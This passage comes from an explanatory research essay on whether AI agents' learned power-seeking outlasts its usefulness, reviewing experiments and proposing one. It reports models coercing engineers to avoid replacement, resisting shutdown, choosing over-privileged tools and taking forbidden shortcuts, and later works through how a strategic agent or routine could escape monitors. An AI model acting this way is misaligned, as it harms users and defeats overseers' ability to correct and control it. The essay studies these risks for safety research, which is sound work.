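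Based on the two counts, 1 and 17, about 6% of the shortcut-taking appears to remain once the shortcut is useless, but with so few cases the true figure could be as high as about 40%. That one case may not be persistence. It wasn't among the three probable scoring errors, so the audit classed it as an attempt to complete the task, and the agent may have misjudged whether the shortcut would help.

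It isn't clear how much models differ in this respect, because the published rates for each model combine all eight conditions. Each model had only 21 runs with a useless shortcut. A model that never took the shortcut in those runs might still take it about 13% of the time.

The official procedure remained open in both of these conditions, which also limits the comparison. Outside the blocked condition, agents completed the task through the official procedure in about 96% of runs, so many may never have seriously considered the shortcut. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, give a formula that makes this problem explicit:

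rate of harmful action = chance of reaching a decision × chance of choosing harm once there

A model that chooses harm in 10% of runs could be reaching the decision every time and choosing harm one time in ten, or reaching it in only a fifth of runs and choosing harm in half of those. When Jaipersaud and Creager tested Qwen2.5-32B in simulated workplaces, its low rates of harmful choices came mostly from runs in which it never clearly chose either way.

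Agents in *Instrumental Choices* began each run afresh, so they had no routine to continue. A stricter test of persistence would let an agent start using a shortcut and then make the shortcut useless. In the task-replacement experiments, models partway through a task often repeated an action that suited only the old task.

### More access than the task needs

Agents quite often use tools with more authority than a task needs when those tools can also complete it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with limited access and three with broader access, and any one of them could complete it. To read a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a calendar tool and one that could also open the user's emails and files.

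Six of the eleven models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the limited ones. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary failures of the limited tools, such as connection errors, made the models more likely to switch to a broader one. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two.

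This counts as power-seeking, but the broader tools were unnecessary rather than useless. After seeing two tools fail, an agent may reasonably expect a third to work better, even if that tool's extra access has nothing to do with the error.

Some models may also have overlooked how much access each tool gave them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this by labelling each tool with its level of access. The labels reduced premature use of the broader tools in every model that had used them at a measurable rate. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not, so the improvement came from the information, not just the extra text. This is hard to explain if the models were seeking access for its own sake, since the labels would have helped them find it.

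### A replacement with the same goals

A model might try to avoid replacement because its successor would pursue different goals. That reason disappears if the successor has the same goals. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested this condition with models in fictional companies. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that models in this condition still sometimes tried to coerce the people responsible for replacing them, but it gives no rate.

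Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the safety of those models, describes a similar test. Claude Opus 4 tried to coerce an engineer in 84% of runs, even though emails stated that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. The model's behaviour therefore depended partly on what would happen to its goals, but most of the coercion persisted when those goals seemed safe.

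The model may still have had a reason to resist, even though this looks like rigid persistence. It might have doubted the emails, or treated its own continued operation as worth protecting regardless of its successor's goals. The system prompt also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and the designers had left it only coercion or replacement. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision-makers, when they were available.

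The rate also depends heavily on the setting. Hryszko ran a simplified version of Lynch's scenario 200 times with each of four models. Claude Opus 4 acted coercively in only 2% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.5%, Grok-4 in 5.5% and GPT-4o in none. Claude Opus 4 resisted less than in Anthropic's test even though the replacement was a competing system, which might have been expected to increase resistance. The two scenarios differed in too many ways to tell what caused the drop, but a rate of 84% in one scenario does not show how the model behaves in general.

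### Resisting shutdown during a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models resist shutdown while solving maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes and criticises their experiment. Thirteen models requested problems one at a time and were told partway through that the next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

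Staying on was useful here because a model that shut down couldn't finish its problems, and the original instructions didn't give shutdown priority. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown request, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they told it to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when they said this instruction took priority over all others.

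Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained much of the effect. Thorstad reports that when they told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to bring it about, resistance disappeared. It didn't return when they added that a more capable system would replace the model. They also asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, when staying on no longer helped with the task, and all three complied every time.

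Of these results, the last comes closest to testing whether models avoid shutdown when doing so has no use, and it shows no persistence. The original behaviour can still be harmful, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its work is hard to stop. But the resistance depended on the work and on the priorities set in the instructions. Thorstad adds that the experiment used one kind of task, with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

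A newer benchmark suggests that agents also give reasons for staying on other than protecting a task. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person left the agent to make or carry out a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown. Agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of all runs, and in 69% of runs where they had to give up access or computing power. Rates for individual models ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

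These rates are much higher than in *Instrumental Choices* partly because delaying a shutdown, or failing to carry it out, also counted. Self-preservation that agents explained by citing their own fate fell only when they were threatened with restrictions instead of deletion. Four other changes reduced self-preservation that agents explained by citing their task. Removing the need to finish a task might therefore leave some self-preservation in place, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

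### Habit, imitation, role-play or misreading

An agent that takes resources it can't use may have formed a habit because gathering them helped during training, but the behaviour could also have other causes. The studies above tested finished models and didn't establish whether the behaviour had ever been useful in training.

One possible cause is imitation of text. Many stories describe an AI that fights to stay switched on, and a model might continue a similar scene in the same way even if it has never gained anything by resisting shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely attribute Claude 4's coercive behaviour to this. At the time, most of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar test, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned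 from its original training text.

To test this, they trained models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, which weren't specifically about blackmail or similar dilemmas, and misaligned behaviour became less common. A larger set of documents, which combined such stories with descriptions of Claude's intended character, reduced the rate of coercion from 65% to 19%. The result shows that text alone can change this behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model had been copying fiction, because the stories may have taught it better values in general.

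Training examples can also teach a model to defend its continued operation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on single answers to questions such as "Are you alive?" Some of the answers argued that shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The model later made similar arguments in longer conversations about shutdown or replacement, although staying on had never helped it complete a task.

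Role-play overlaps with imitation, but in role-play the behaviour depends on the character the model is playing. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test of research sabotage when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. In Hryszko's experiment, a few sentences describing the model as a trusted colleague reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercion from 41.5% to 19%. The model's stated goal and the threat of replacement were unchanged, so the goal alone can't explain the rate.

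Lynch's study provides evidence against another explanation, that a model misbehaves because it recognises a scenario as fiction and plays along. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to coercion in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it called the situation an evaluation. But these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and the model could have been playing a character without saying so. Jaipersaud and Creager found that adding a fictional setting made their model less inclined to choose harm, though it ranked the conflicts in much the same order.

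Finally, a model may misread the situation. It might not recognize that a tool gives it broad access, that a shortcut no longer helps or that a shutdown request takes priority. Some participants in devaluation experiments likewise kept pressing a key because they misunderstood what it did.

Misreading is the easiest of these explanations to test. Researchers could ask the model what the action would achieve, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question didn't prompt it to reconsider. They could then tell the model plainly that the action was useless. If the model stopped, it had probably misread the situation, although a reminder might also interrupt a habit.

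To separate habit from imitation and role-play, researchers would need to control what the model had learned. They could train two copies of a model on the same stories and tasks, with extra computing power that speeds up the work for only one copy. If only that copy kept collecting computing power after it stopped being useful, the likely cause would be that it had been useful during training. If both copies collected it equally, imitation or role-play would be more plausible, and researchers could test how much each contributed by changing the AI's name or making the scenario less dramatic.

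## Would learned power-seeking outlast its purpose?

The maze agent that kept collecting keys is the closest anyone has come to training an AI to gather a resource because it was useful and then making it useless. But that agent couldn't reason about what keys were for, and its training hardly distinguished useful keys from surplus ones. Studies of language models, which can reason, have tested either routines that had nothing to do with power or power-seeking that nobody had deliberately trained. No single case answers the question, so the table compares several:

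| Subject | Training | What changed | Feedback in the test | Did the behaviour persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Pressing a lever for a drink | The mice had drunk their fill | None | Only after longer practice |
| The same mice | The same | Each press delayed the next drink | Missed drinks | Much more after longer practice |
| Rats | Pressing for alcohol for about half a year | The rats had just drunk alcohol freely | None | No |
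| People | Pressing a button for snacks | They had eaten their fill | None | In many, but not clearly more after longer practice |
| People | Pressing keys for coins | Not pressing paid more often | Coins won or missed | In some, but no more after longer practice |
| Maze agent | Opening chests with keys | Keys outnumbered chests | None it could learn from | Yes |
| Language-model agents | Chores, experiments or shopping | A new task replaced the old one | None | Usually more after longer training |
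| Copies of o3 | Reinforcement learning | Beliefs about what the grader rewards | None | The later copy adjusted more |
| Office agents | No known training on the shortcut | The shortcut no longer helped | Policy documents | Almost never |

### What the cases have in common

Behaviour persisted in cases where training had seldom separated it from its purpose. The mice always wanted the drink, and pressing always earned it eventually. The maze agent almost never met a key it couldn't use, and the language-model agents only saw actions that suited their task. Training that includes some cases where the behaviour doesn't serve its purpose seems to prevent persistence. Rats stayed goal-directed when half the signals ended without food, and a game-playing agent didn't run past the coin when a small share of its training levels put the coin in random places.

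Training without exceptions doesn't always produce persistence, though. The rats that pressed for alcohol always got it in the end, yet they pressed less once they'd had enough. They were on a ratio schedule, where working harder always earned more.

The cases differ more in what the subject knew. The mice still knew about the outcome, since silencing a small part of the brain made them act on that knowledge. The maze agent had probably never learned what the surplus keys were worth. At least one language model could restate its new task correctly and then carry out the old one. Prompting an agent to use knowledge it already has might stop the old behavior, but an agent that never had the knowledge needs more training.

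The office agents are weak evidence either way. They rarely took a useless shortcut, but they had no known history of benefiting from that shortcut, and they started each run from scratch.

### From reinforced actions to a taste for power

Alex Turner, the lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, has argued that training could give AI agents a preference for power in itself, in addition to any practical reasons they have for seeking it. His argument has six premises:

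1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and those behaviours will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. There is a decent chance that the reinforced parts of the network will prioritise power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

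He concludes that there is a decent chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can.

Companies already use AI in the way the premise about autonomous agents describes. Whether reinforced behaviours generalise is less certain. In the task-replacement experiments, trained actions carried over to situations where they no longer made sense, but those situations were familiar. A routine for acquiring cloud credits might not extend to acquiring influence over people.

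Whether many tasks involve power-seeking depends on what counts as power-seeking. An agent that asks for a password it needs for its job gains access, but no more than the job requires. Training will reinforce plenty of actions like this. Power-seeking in the stricter sense, taking more than the task requires, is presumably rarer in training, and some developers penalise it. Turner's argument can still work if agents that learn to acquire what a task requires generalise to taking more, but this is an additional assumption. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* also argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks favours instrumental power-seeking, but that supervised fine-tuning could remove much of the tendency afterwards.

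Agents also often have another way to complete a task. The office agents nearly always used the official procedure when it was open, and took the forbidden shortcut much more often when that procedure was blocked. The amount of power-seeking that training reinforces will therefore depend on how often the tasks leave no alternative.

### What reinforcement can and can't explain

If some attempts at a task involve gathering resources and those attempts succeed more often, training will make gathering more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives an equation for this, which biologists first used to describe natural selection. For a trait that an observer can read off from the model's output, it is:

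change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an attempt shows, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that attempt. Cov, the covariance, is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose a model gathers extra computing power in 20% of its attempts, and a training step multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95. Their share rises to 0.20 × 1.2 = 24%, and the covariance equals this increase, 0.04. The researchers checked the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions accompanied by a user's hints. They rewarded only correct answers, and the equation closely tracked how much incorrect hints swayed the model during training.

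If extra computing power stops affecting success, attempts with and without gathering become equally likely to earn a reward, so the covariance in the equation is zero. The share of attempts that include gathering then stays at 24% however long training continues, unless gathering lowers the reward. If wasted time made training multiply the probability of those attempts by 0.9, for example, the share would drop to 21.6% in one step. Ordinary training therefore has no particular tendency to remove a useless routine that doesn't lower the reward. In practice, other changes in the model could also push the share up or down, so zero covariance doesn't guarantee that the routine will last.

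The equation can't show why the model gathers resources. If every training task needs computing power, a model that checks whether it needs it and one that always takes it will behave identically, and training will reinforce both. This is the gap between Turner's fifth premise and his sixth. Reinforcement makes an action more common, but the model might still take that action only when it's useful.

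In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) uses "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. One example, from Turner, makes a robot grab a piece of rubbish whenever it detects one near the centre of its view. The pattern doesn't include any reason for collecting rubbish. A similar pattern for acquiring computing power would be a habit, and it could persist even if the AI didn't value power.

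Turner's conclusion is stronger than that. A habit is tied to the situations and methods that training reinforced, whereas an agent that wants power for its own sake should also look for new ways to get it. The overtrained mice are evidence for habits, because they kept working for a drink they didn't currently want and nothing suggests that they had come to enjoy pressing. The maze agent is more ambiguous. It navigated unfamiliar mazes to reach surplus keys and sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which looks like pursuing keys as a goal, but it only ever had one way to collect them.

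A related idea is intrinsification, in which an AI comes to value a condition for its own sake because that condition so often accompanies success. People may do this with money, wanting it first for what it can buy and later for its own sake. Turner's sixth premise depends on this process. Devaluation experiments usually can't distinguish it from habit, because an animal that had come to value pressing a lever would also keep pressing after the reward was devalued.

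One objection to Turner's argument is that it adds nothing to the usual account, on which agents seek power because power is useful. Turner predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in unfamiliar situations in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan. But a sensible agent might do the same, for example by reserving spare computing power without knowing how it would use it, much as people buy insurance. Turner reportedly responded that he means an agent that seeks power without any such plan. The two views lead to different predictions only when the agent knows that the spare capacity can't be useful, now or later. None of the existing studies of language models established that an agent with a trained routine knew this.

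### Thinking again about what the routine is for

Unlike the maze agent, a language model can reconsider what it is doing. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, imagines a capable and well-meaning AI agent that breaks a long job into parts. When it finishes collecting reviews of a product, it asks why it was collecting them and recalls that it was supposed to evaluate the product. Herd describes this as a shift from habitual to goal-directed thinking. An agent that asked why it was keeping a stock of computing power might find that it no longer had a reason to.

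Evidence from people suggests that this can work, since they mostly override a practised response if they have time. Language models have been less reliable. The model that restated its task and then put a phone in the wrong place had written down all the information it needed. Reasoning will end a routine only if it includes checking whether the action still has a use, and training may not have taught the model to do that.

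The routine might also be part of the model's reasoning. A model that has often succeeded after writing that it should first secure more resources may write the same thing when it doesn't need them. Giving it more time to think would only give it more chances to repeat that step.

Herd thinks an agent that keeps asking why it does things might also question the goal its user gave it, and that nobody can yet predict what it would conclude. It might notice that its goals could change and decide to protect the ones it considers most important. Power could help it do so, which would give the agent a new reason to continue its learned power-seeking.

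### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

Companies also train language models on a great variety of tasks, which may favour reasoning about reward over fixed routines and is another reason to doubt that power-seeking would persist. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reasoning about reward from merely earning it by unintended means. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles because that scored points, though it had no concept of reward. A model that reasons about reward should stop gathering resources once they no longer improve its score, whereas one like the boat-racing agent might carry on.

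*Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which reasoning about reward can beat a local routine on a single task if it starts out more effective or improves faster. Adding tasks strengthens this reasoning when what the AI learns about reward on one task carries over to others. The rarer the reasoning is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. The mathematical model assumes that practice with routines doesn't make reasoning about reward more effective, which the paper acknowledges is probably unrealistic.

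Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favours reward-seeking.

The main experimental support for that idea is that a later copy of o3 responded more to its beliefs about the grader than an earlier copy did. This effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's, so the prediction could still be right, but the main evidence for it comes from a single training run of one model.

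Even if the prediction is right, power-seeking could still persist. Gathering resources is a strategy that works in many settings, and *Physics of RL* notes in a footnote that much of its analysis could apply equally well to instrumental power-seeking. Varied training might therefore produce a general rule to acquire resources first. Training on tasks in which extra resources are useless or harmful should prevent this, but training on many different tasks that all reward acquisition would not. The agent that hoarded shields stopped doing so after training on longer episodes, which included times without monsters.

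Reward-seeking could also outlast its purpose. A deployed model may have no grader, and if it still reasons about how to please one, that reasoning has become a habit.

### How strong is the pull towards power?

Some philosophers think the usual reasons to expect power-seeking are too weak. Those reasons rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that because power is useful for many goals, agents with very different goals will tend to seek it.

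In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI agents care so little about anything else that they would disempower humanity.

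Thorstad also objects to the theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem counts how many ways of assigning rewards favour each choice, and few favour shutdown because it leads to only one state. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents will prefer to enter it. Either developers could avoid the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

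Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He asks whether an agent with random final goals would be more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power. He finds some truth in the idea that it would, but many options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

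*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* responds to a different worry, that the original theorem covers only optimal agents. It proves that many ways of making decisions produce power-seeking tendencies, as long as changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes. This makes the theorems more relevant to trained systems, but it doesn't address Thorstad's objection about counting.

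These arguments matter less for the question of persistence than they seem to. Tarsney's agent chooses by comparing what each option makes possible from now on, regardless of what it did before, so it can't have habits. It would give up a burdensome resource as soon as the resource stopped being useful. Turner's argument about reinforcement, by contrast, requires only training tasks in which acquiring power leads to reward, and developers can create those whether or not power is useful for most goals. Weak convergence would make such tasks less common, which would weaken Turner's argument without refuting it.

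Thorstad challenges persistence most directly in the case of language models. He accepts that a simple agent might hoard keys, but thinks a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to. GPT-4o explained to him that collecting keys without opening chests would be counterproductive. But a model that can explain a mistake when asked may still make it while working. The experiments in which models repeated actions that suited an old task are better evidence of how models behave while working, and they show that further training can make capable language models less sensitive to what they have been asked to do. Thorstad has a stronger case when he says that no known example comes close to a failure that would cause a catastrophe.

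### A rat can unlearn during the test

Each time a mouse presses a lever that no longer affects its food, its brain changes a little as it learns, and over several days it presses less. By contrast, a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it.

Suppose a model with fixed weights has a 90% chance of requesting extra computing power in a certain situation. If it meets that situation in a thousand separate conversations with no shared memory, it will make about 900 requests. The chance will still be 90% afterward, even if the extra computing power was never useful.

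The model's behaviour can change within a conversation, because each new message becomes part of what it responds to. If a message shows that its last request achieved nothing, it may not make another. But the next conversation starts from the same weights, so the routine can return, much as rats resumed pressing when they went back to the box where they had formed the habit. New instructions or notes kept between conversations could prevent this, but only if the model reads and acts on them.

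A routine in a model with fixed weights can end only if something in the model's context leads it to act differently, through reasoning or a simpler response to what it reads, or if developers train it again. This is an inference from how these models run, and no experiment has yet compared how long a routine lasts in a model and in an animal. Retraining may fail to remove the routine if useless acquisition carries no penalty, because attempts with and without it would earn the same reward.

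Fixed weights also have an advantage. If habits grow by repetition, a rat strengthens its habit with every lever press, rewarded or not, whereas a deployed model can't strengthen its routine by repeating it.

The contrast would shrink if models kept learning while in use. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed describe plans to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn everything in advance. An agent that kept learning could unlearn a useless routine, as a rat does, but it could also acquire new ones after its developers had finished testing it.

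### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test persistence by training a language-model agent to run data-processing jobs before a deadline. The agent can request extra computing credits, which takes a little time. In training, it finishes 80% of jobs with extra credits and 40% without, so ΔP, the increase in the completion rate from requesting them, is 0.4. The researchers save copies of the agent after, say, 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 training updates.

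They then move the jobs to a faster machine, on which the agent finishes 80% with or without extra credits. ΔP is now zero. The instructions explain this and add that unused credits expire when the job ends, so the agent can't justify a request as insurance. Before scoring a copy, the researchers ask a duplicate of it what the credits would achieve, to make sure it has understood. A useful measure is:

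persistence = request rate when credits are useless / request rate when they help

If an early copy requests credits in 60% of jobs when they help and 6% when they don't, its persistence is 0.1. If a late copy's rates are 90% and 45%, its persistence is 0.5. A rise like this would mean the agent once took usefulness into account and then largely stopped. If even the earliest competent copy scored close to 1, the agent would be more like the maze agent, which may never have learned the difference.

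Each copy would take the test with and without feedback, and with and without time to reason. In the conditions without feedback, the job would end before the agent saw any result. An additional test would offer the agent an unfamiliar way to get credits, such as persuading a colleague to give up theirs. The possible explanations predict different results in the tests without feedback:

| What the agent has learned | Acting at once | Time to reason | Unfamiliar way to get credits |
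|---|---|---|---|
| To check whether credits help | Stops | Stops | Ignores it |
| A routine it can override | Continues | Usually stops | Ignores it |
| A routine within its reasoning | Continues | Continues | Probably ignores it |
| To want credits for themselves | Continues | Continues | Uses it |

The last column matters most for Turner's argument because it separates a habit of requesting credits from a preference for having them. The separation would be imperfect, since a language model might have learned a routine general enough to cover any source of credits. If it gets feedback, a model with an ordinary routine should request fewer credits as the job goes on. Testing it again in a new conversation would show whether the routine comes back.

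Two comparison groups would help explain any persistence. In one, the instructions would require the agent to request credits just as often during training, but the credits would never affect its success. If this group persisted just as much after the requirement was removed, repetition would be enough to create the routine. In the other, credits would help in only half of the training jobs, and the instructions would make clear which ones. Rats stayed goal-directed when only half of their signals led to food, so this group should persist less.

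The experiment would need about 435 independent jobs for each copy in each condition to have an 80% chance of telling a request rate of 5% from one of 10%. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because thousands of tests on one trained agent can't show whether another would turn out the same way.

Finally, the researchers could continue training the late copies on the faster machine. Some copies would still lose a little time with each request, while others would lose none. If the equation for hitchhiking traits applies here, the routine should decline in the first group and could last indefinitely in the second.

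## Does rigidity make power-seeking more or less dangerous?

Suppose an experiment found that an AI agent kept requesting computing credits after they had stopped being useful. How alarming this is depends on which agent it is compared with. The rigid agent looks worse than one that takes resources only when its task needs them, since that agent would have stopped. But it looks safer than an agent that wants power and plans how to get it, which might have hidden its interest in credits during the test. No experiment has yet compared the harm such agents do, so both judgments rest mostly on argument.

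### What a pure routine lacks

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, lists what an AI needs before it will "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in harmful ways its developers never intended. He groups the prerequisites under three headings:

- **Agency:** The AI can make plans and choose between them, and its behaviour comes from this planning. It sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers include going rogue.
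- **Motivation:** It cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.
- **Incentives:** Going rogue looks better to it than its best alternative, all things considered.

A routine for grabbing computing quota lacks most of these features. The model may be able to plan, but planning doesn't produce this action. Carlsmith draws the same distinction, noting that a language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. Since expected outcomes don't guide the routine, it has no time horizon, and incentives play no part in it. It also includes no plan for using the quota, so any harm would come from side effects, such as shortages for other users, or from somebody else exploiting the stockpile.

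But Carlsmith's prerequisites describe the standard case, and he accepts that AIs can behave irrationally. He focuses on rational power-seeking because it's less clear why many different AIs would converge on the irrational kind. Similar training could make them converge. If several companies reward agents on tasks where extra computing power helps, their models might all learn to grab it, even when it doesn't benefit them.

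### When the purpose or the incentives change

An agent that gathers computing power for a particular job has a natural stopping point. If the gathering has become routine, the obvious danger is that it continues after the job is done, or after someone has explained that the job no longer needs doing.

But many goals have no such point. Carlsmith gives the example of people who value money for its own sake and also make money to start businesses that will make more. A routine that takes the same amount each time may take far less than an agent like that. The routine also gives the model no reason to resist retraining, whereas an agent with long-term goals might try to protect them.

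Rigidity also makes incentives less useful. In Carlsmith's account, an AI deciding whether to go rogue weighs how satisfied it is with behaving well, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. He doesn't assume that an AI calculates exact expected values, but a formula shows how the four fit together. If p is the chance of success, the AI goes rogue when:

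p × (value of the power − cost of getting it) − (1 − p) × cost of failure > value of behaving well

In an invented example, an employee could steal from her company with a 0.9 chance of success. She values the money at 10 and keeping her job honestly at 3. She counts the lying and stealing as a loss of 2, and failure as a loss of 8. The left side is 0.9 × (10 − 2) − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than 3, so she steals. If the company announces a punishment that raises the loss from failure to 60, the left side falls to 1.2 and she stays honest. She would also stay honest if the punishment were unchanged but the value of her job rose to 7.

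A routine involves no such comparison. Like the cached values in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, it doesn't respond to a punishment or reward that someone has only announced.

Habitual power-seeking would undermine one proposed safety measure. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that if AIs mainly want to do well in training and evaluation, for example by earning a high reward, developers should give them most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. The AIs would then have less reason to undermine their developers. But an AI with a habit of taking computing power might keep taking it after its developers had given it plenty, like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food when it is full.

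The same insensitivity offers some protection against people other than the developers. Redwood Research warns that hostile people or other AIs can easily win over an AI that takes little to satisfy. Their promises would affect a routine no more than the developers' promises do, although someone who knew what triggered the routine could set it off deliberately.

Penalties may still work once the learner experiences them. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* notes that goal-directed control usually overrides habits when an animal is punished, but that some rats keep taking cocaine despite foot shocks. A language model with fixed weights would have to encounter the penalty in further training or in its context.

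Developers can also restrict what an AI is able to do, which Carlsmith calls option control. A hard cap on computing, for example, doesn't depend on the AI's goals. It should stop a simple routine, but an agent that plans may look for a way around it.

### Many copies in many settings

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and Carlsmith points out that copies with the same weights are likely to be aligned or misaligned together. If 10,000 copies each reserve one spare processor, other users lose 10,000 processors, although no copy planned to take that many.

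Carlsmith argues that anyone who predicts a disaster from many AIs acting separately has to explain why they all go rogue at about the same time. If they do so months apart, people can catch one and fix the problem before the next. A shared routine could explain the timing. For example, a software update that makes every job look short of computing power might trigger the routine in all the copies on the same day.

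The similarity between copies also helps developers, because they can study one copy to learn what the others will do and correct them all with one change to the weights. Copies that share only a routine also have no common plan to protect. Carlsmith worries that an AI assigned to monitor another might approve behaviour it recognises as dangerous, but a monitor has no reason to do that just because it shares a routine for grabbing quota.

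A correction made in one setting may not hold in another. Rats that have stopped pressing in one box can start again in a different box, and a model that no longer hoards quota in its developers' tests might still hoard it on a customer's system. Developers would need to test the correction in many settings.

Such testing is more informative about a routine than about a strategic agent. If developers test 300 settings chosen at random from those the model will meet in use, and the routine never appears, they can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 1% of settings. This calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. An agent that recognises tests could pass all 300 and still misbehave later.

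### The chance of getting caught

Harmless tests are therefore more likely to expose a routine, which involves no thought about detection. Redwood Research expects developers to notice reward-seeking AIs early for a similar reason. Many of these AIs care only about their current task, so they can't wait for a better opportunity and have little reason to worry about people finding out later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a routine takes spare computing quota 50 times, with an independent 10% chance of detection each time. The probability that it is never detected is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A strategic agent that acts only once, when the chance of detection is 1%, has a 99% chance of going undetected.

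The routine's poor odds of escaping notice depend on each grab's chance of detection being independent of the others. A monitor that doesn't recognise one grab as suspicious may not recognise any of them. In the extreme case, the monitor has a 90% chance of missing every grab and a 10% chance of catching every one. Each grab still has a 10% chance of detection, but the routine now escapes notice 90% of the time.

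The comparison also assumes that the early grabs do little damage. Suppose instead that the first successful grab does irreversible harm, perhaps by shutting down a hospital's computers, and that detection stops a grab before it succeeds. The routine's first attempt does the harm 90% of the time, and later attempts add little to that risk. The strategic agent would succeed in 99% of its attempts, but if it found a good enough opportunity in only one deployment out of five, it would do the harm in about 20% of deployments (0.2 × 0.99). The routine is then more than four times as likely to cause the harm, even though it is almost certain to get caught eventually.

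If monitors noticed grabs only after they happened, the routine would do the harm every time it ran. If 50 copies acted at once and each had an independent chance of being detected, at least one would almost certainly succeed, even if monitors stopped every grab they detected.

Developers may notice the problem and still not fix it. Redwood Research suggests that early misbehaviour may never look serious enough to make companies slow down. It also warns that training an AI not to misbehave visibly can make it better at hiding. A routine provides no motive to hide, but if developers penalise only the grabs that set off an alarm, the model may still learn to take amounts too small to set it off.

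### When the usual method stops working

A pure routine doesn't adapt to obstacles. If the agent always gets its quota through one tool, removing the tool should end the behaviour.

People with habits often do adapt, because they can also plan. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks out of habit to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he realises his mistake, he plans a new route and gets in through another door. An AI agent that can reason might likewise look for another source of quota when a tool is missing.

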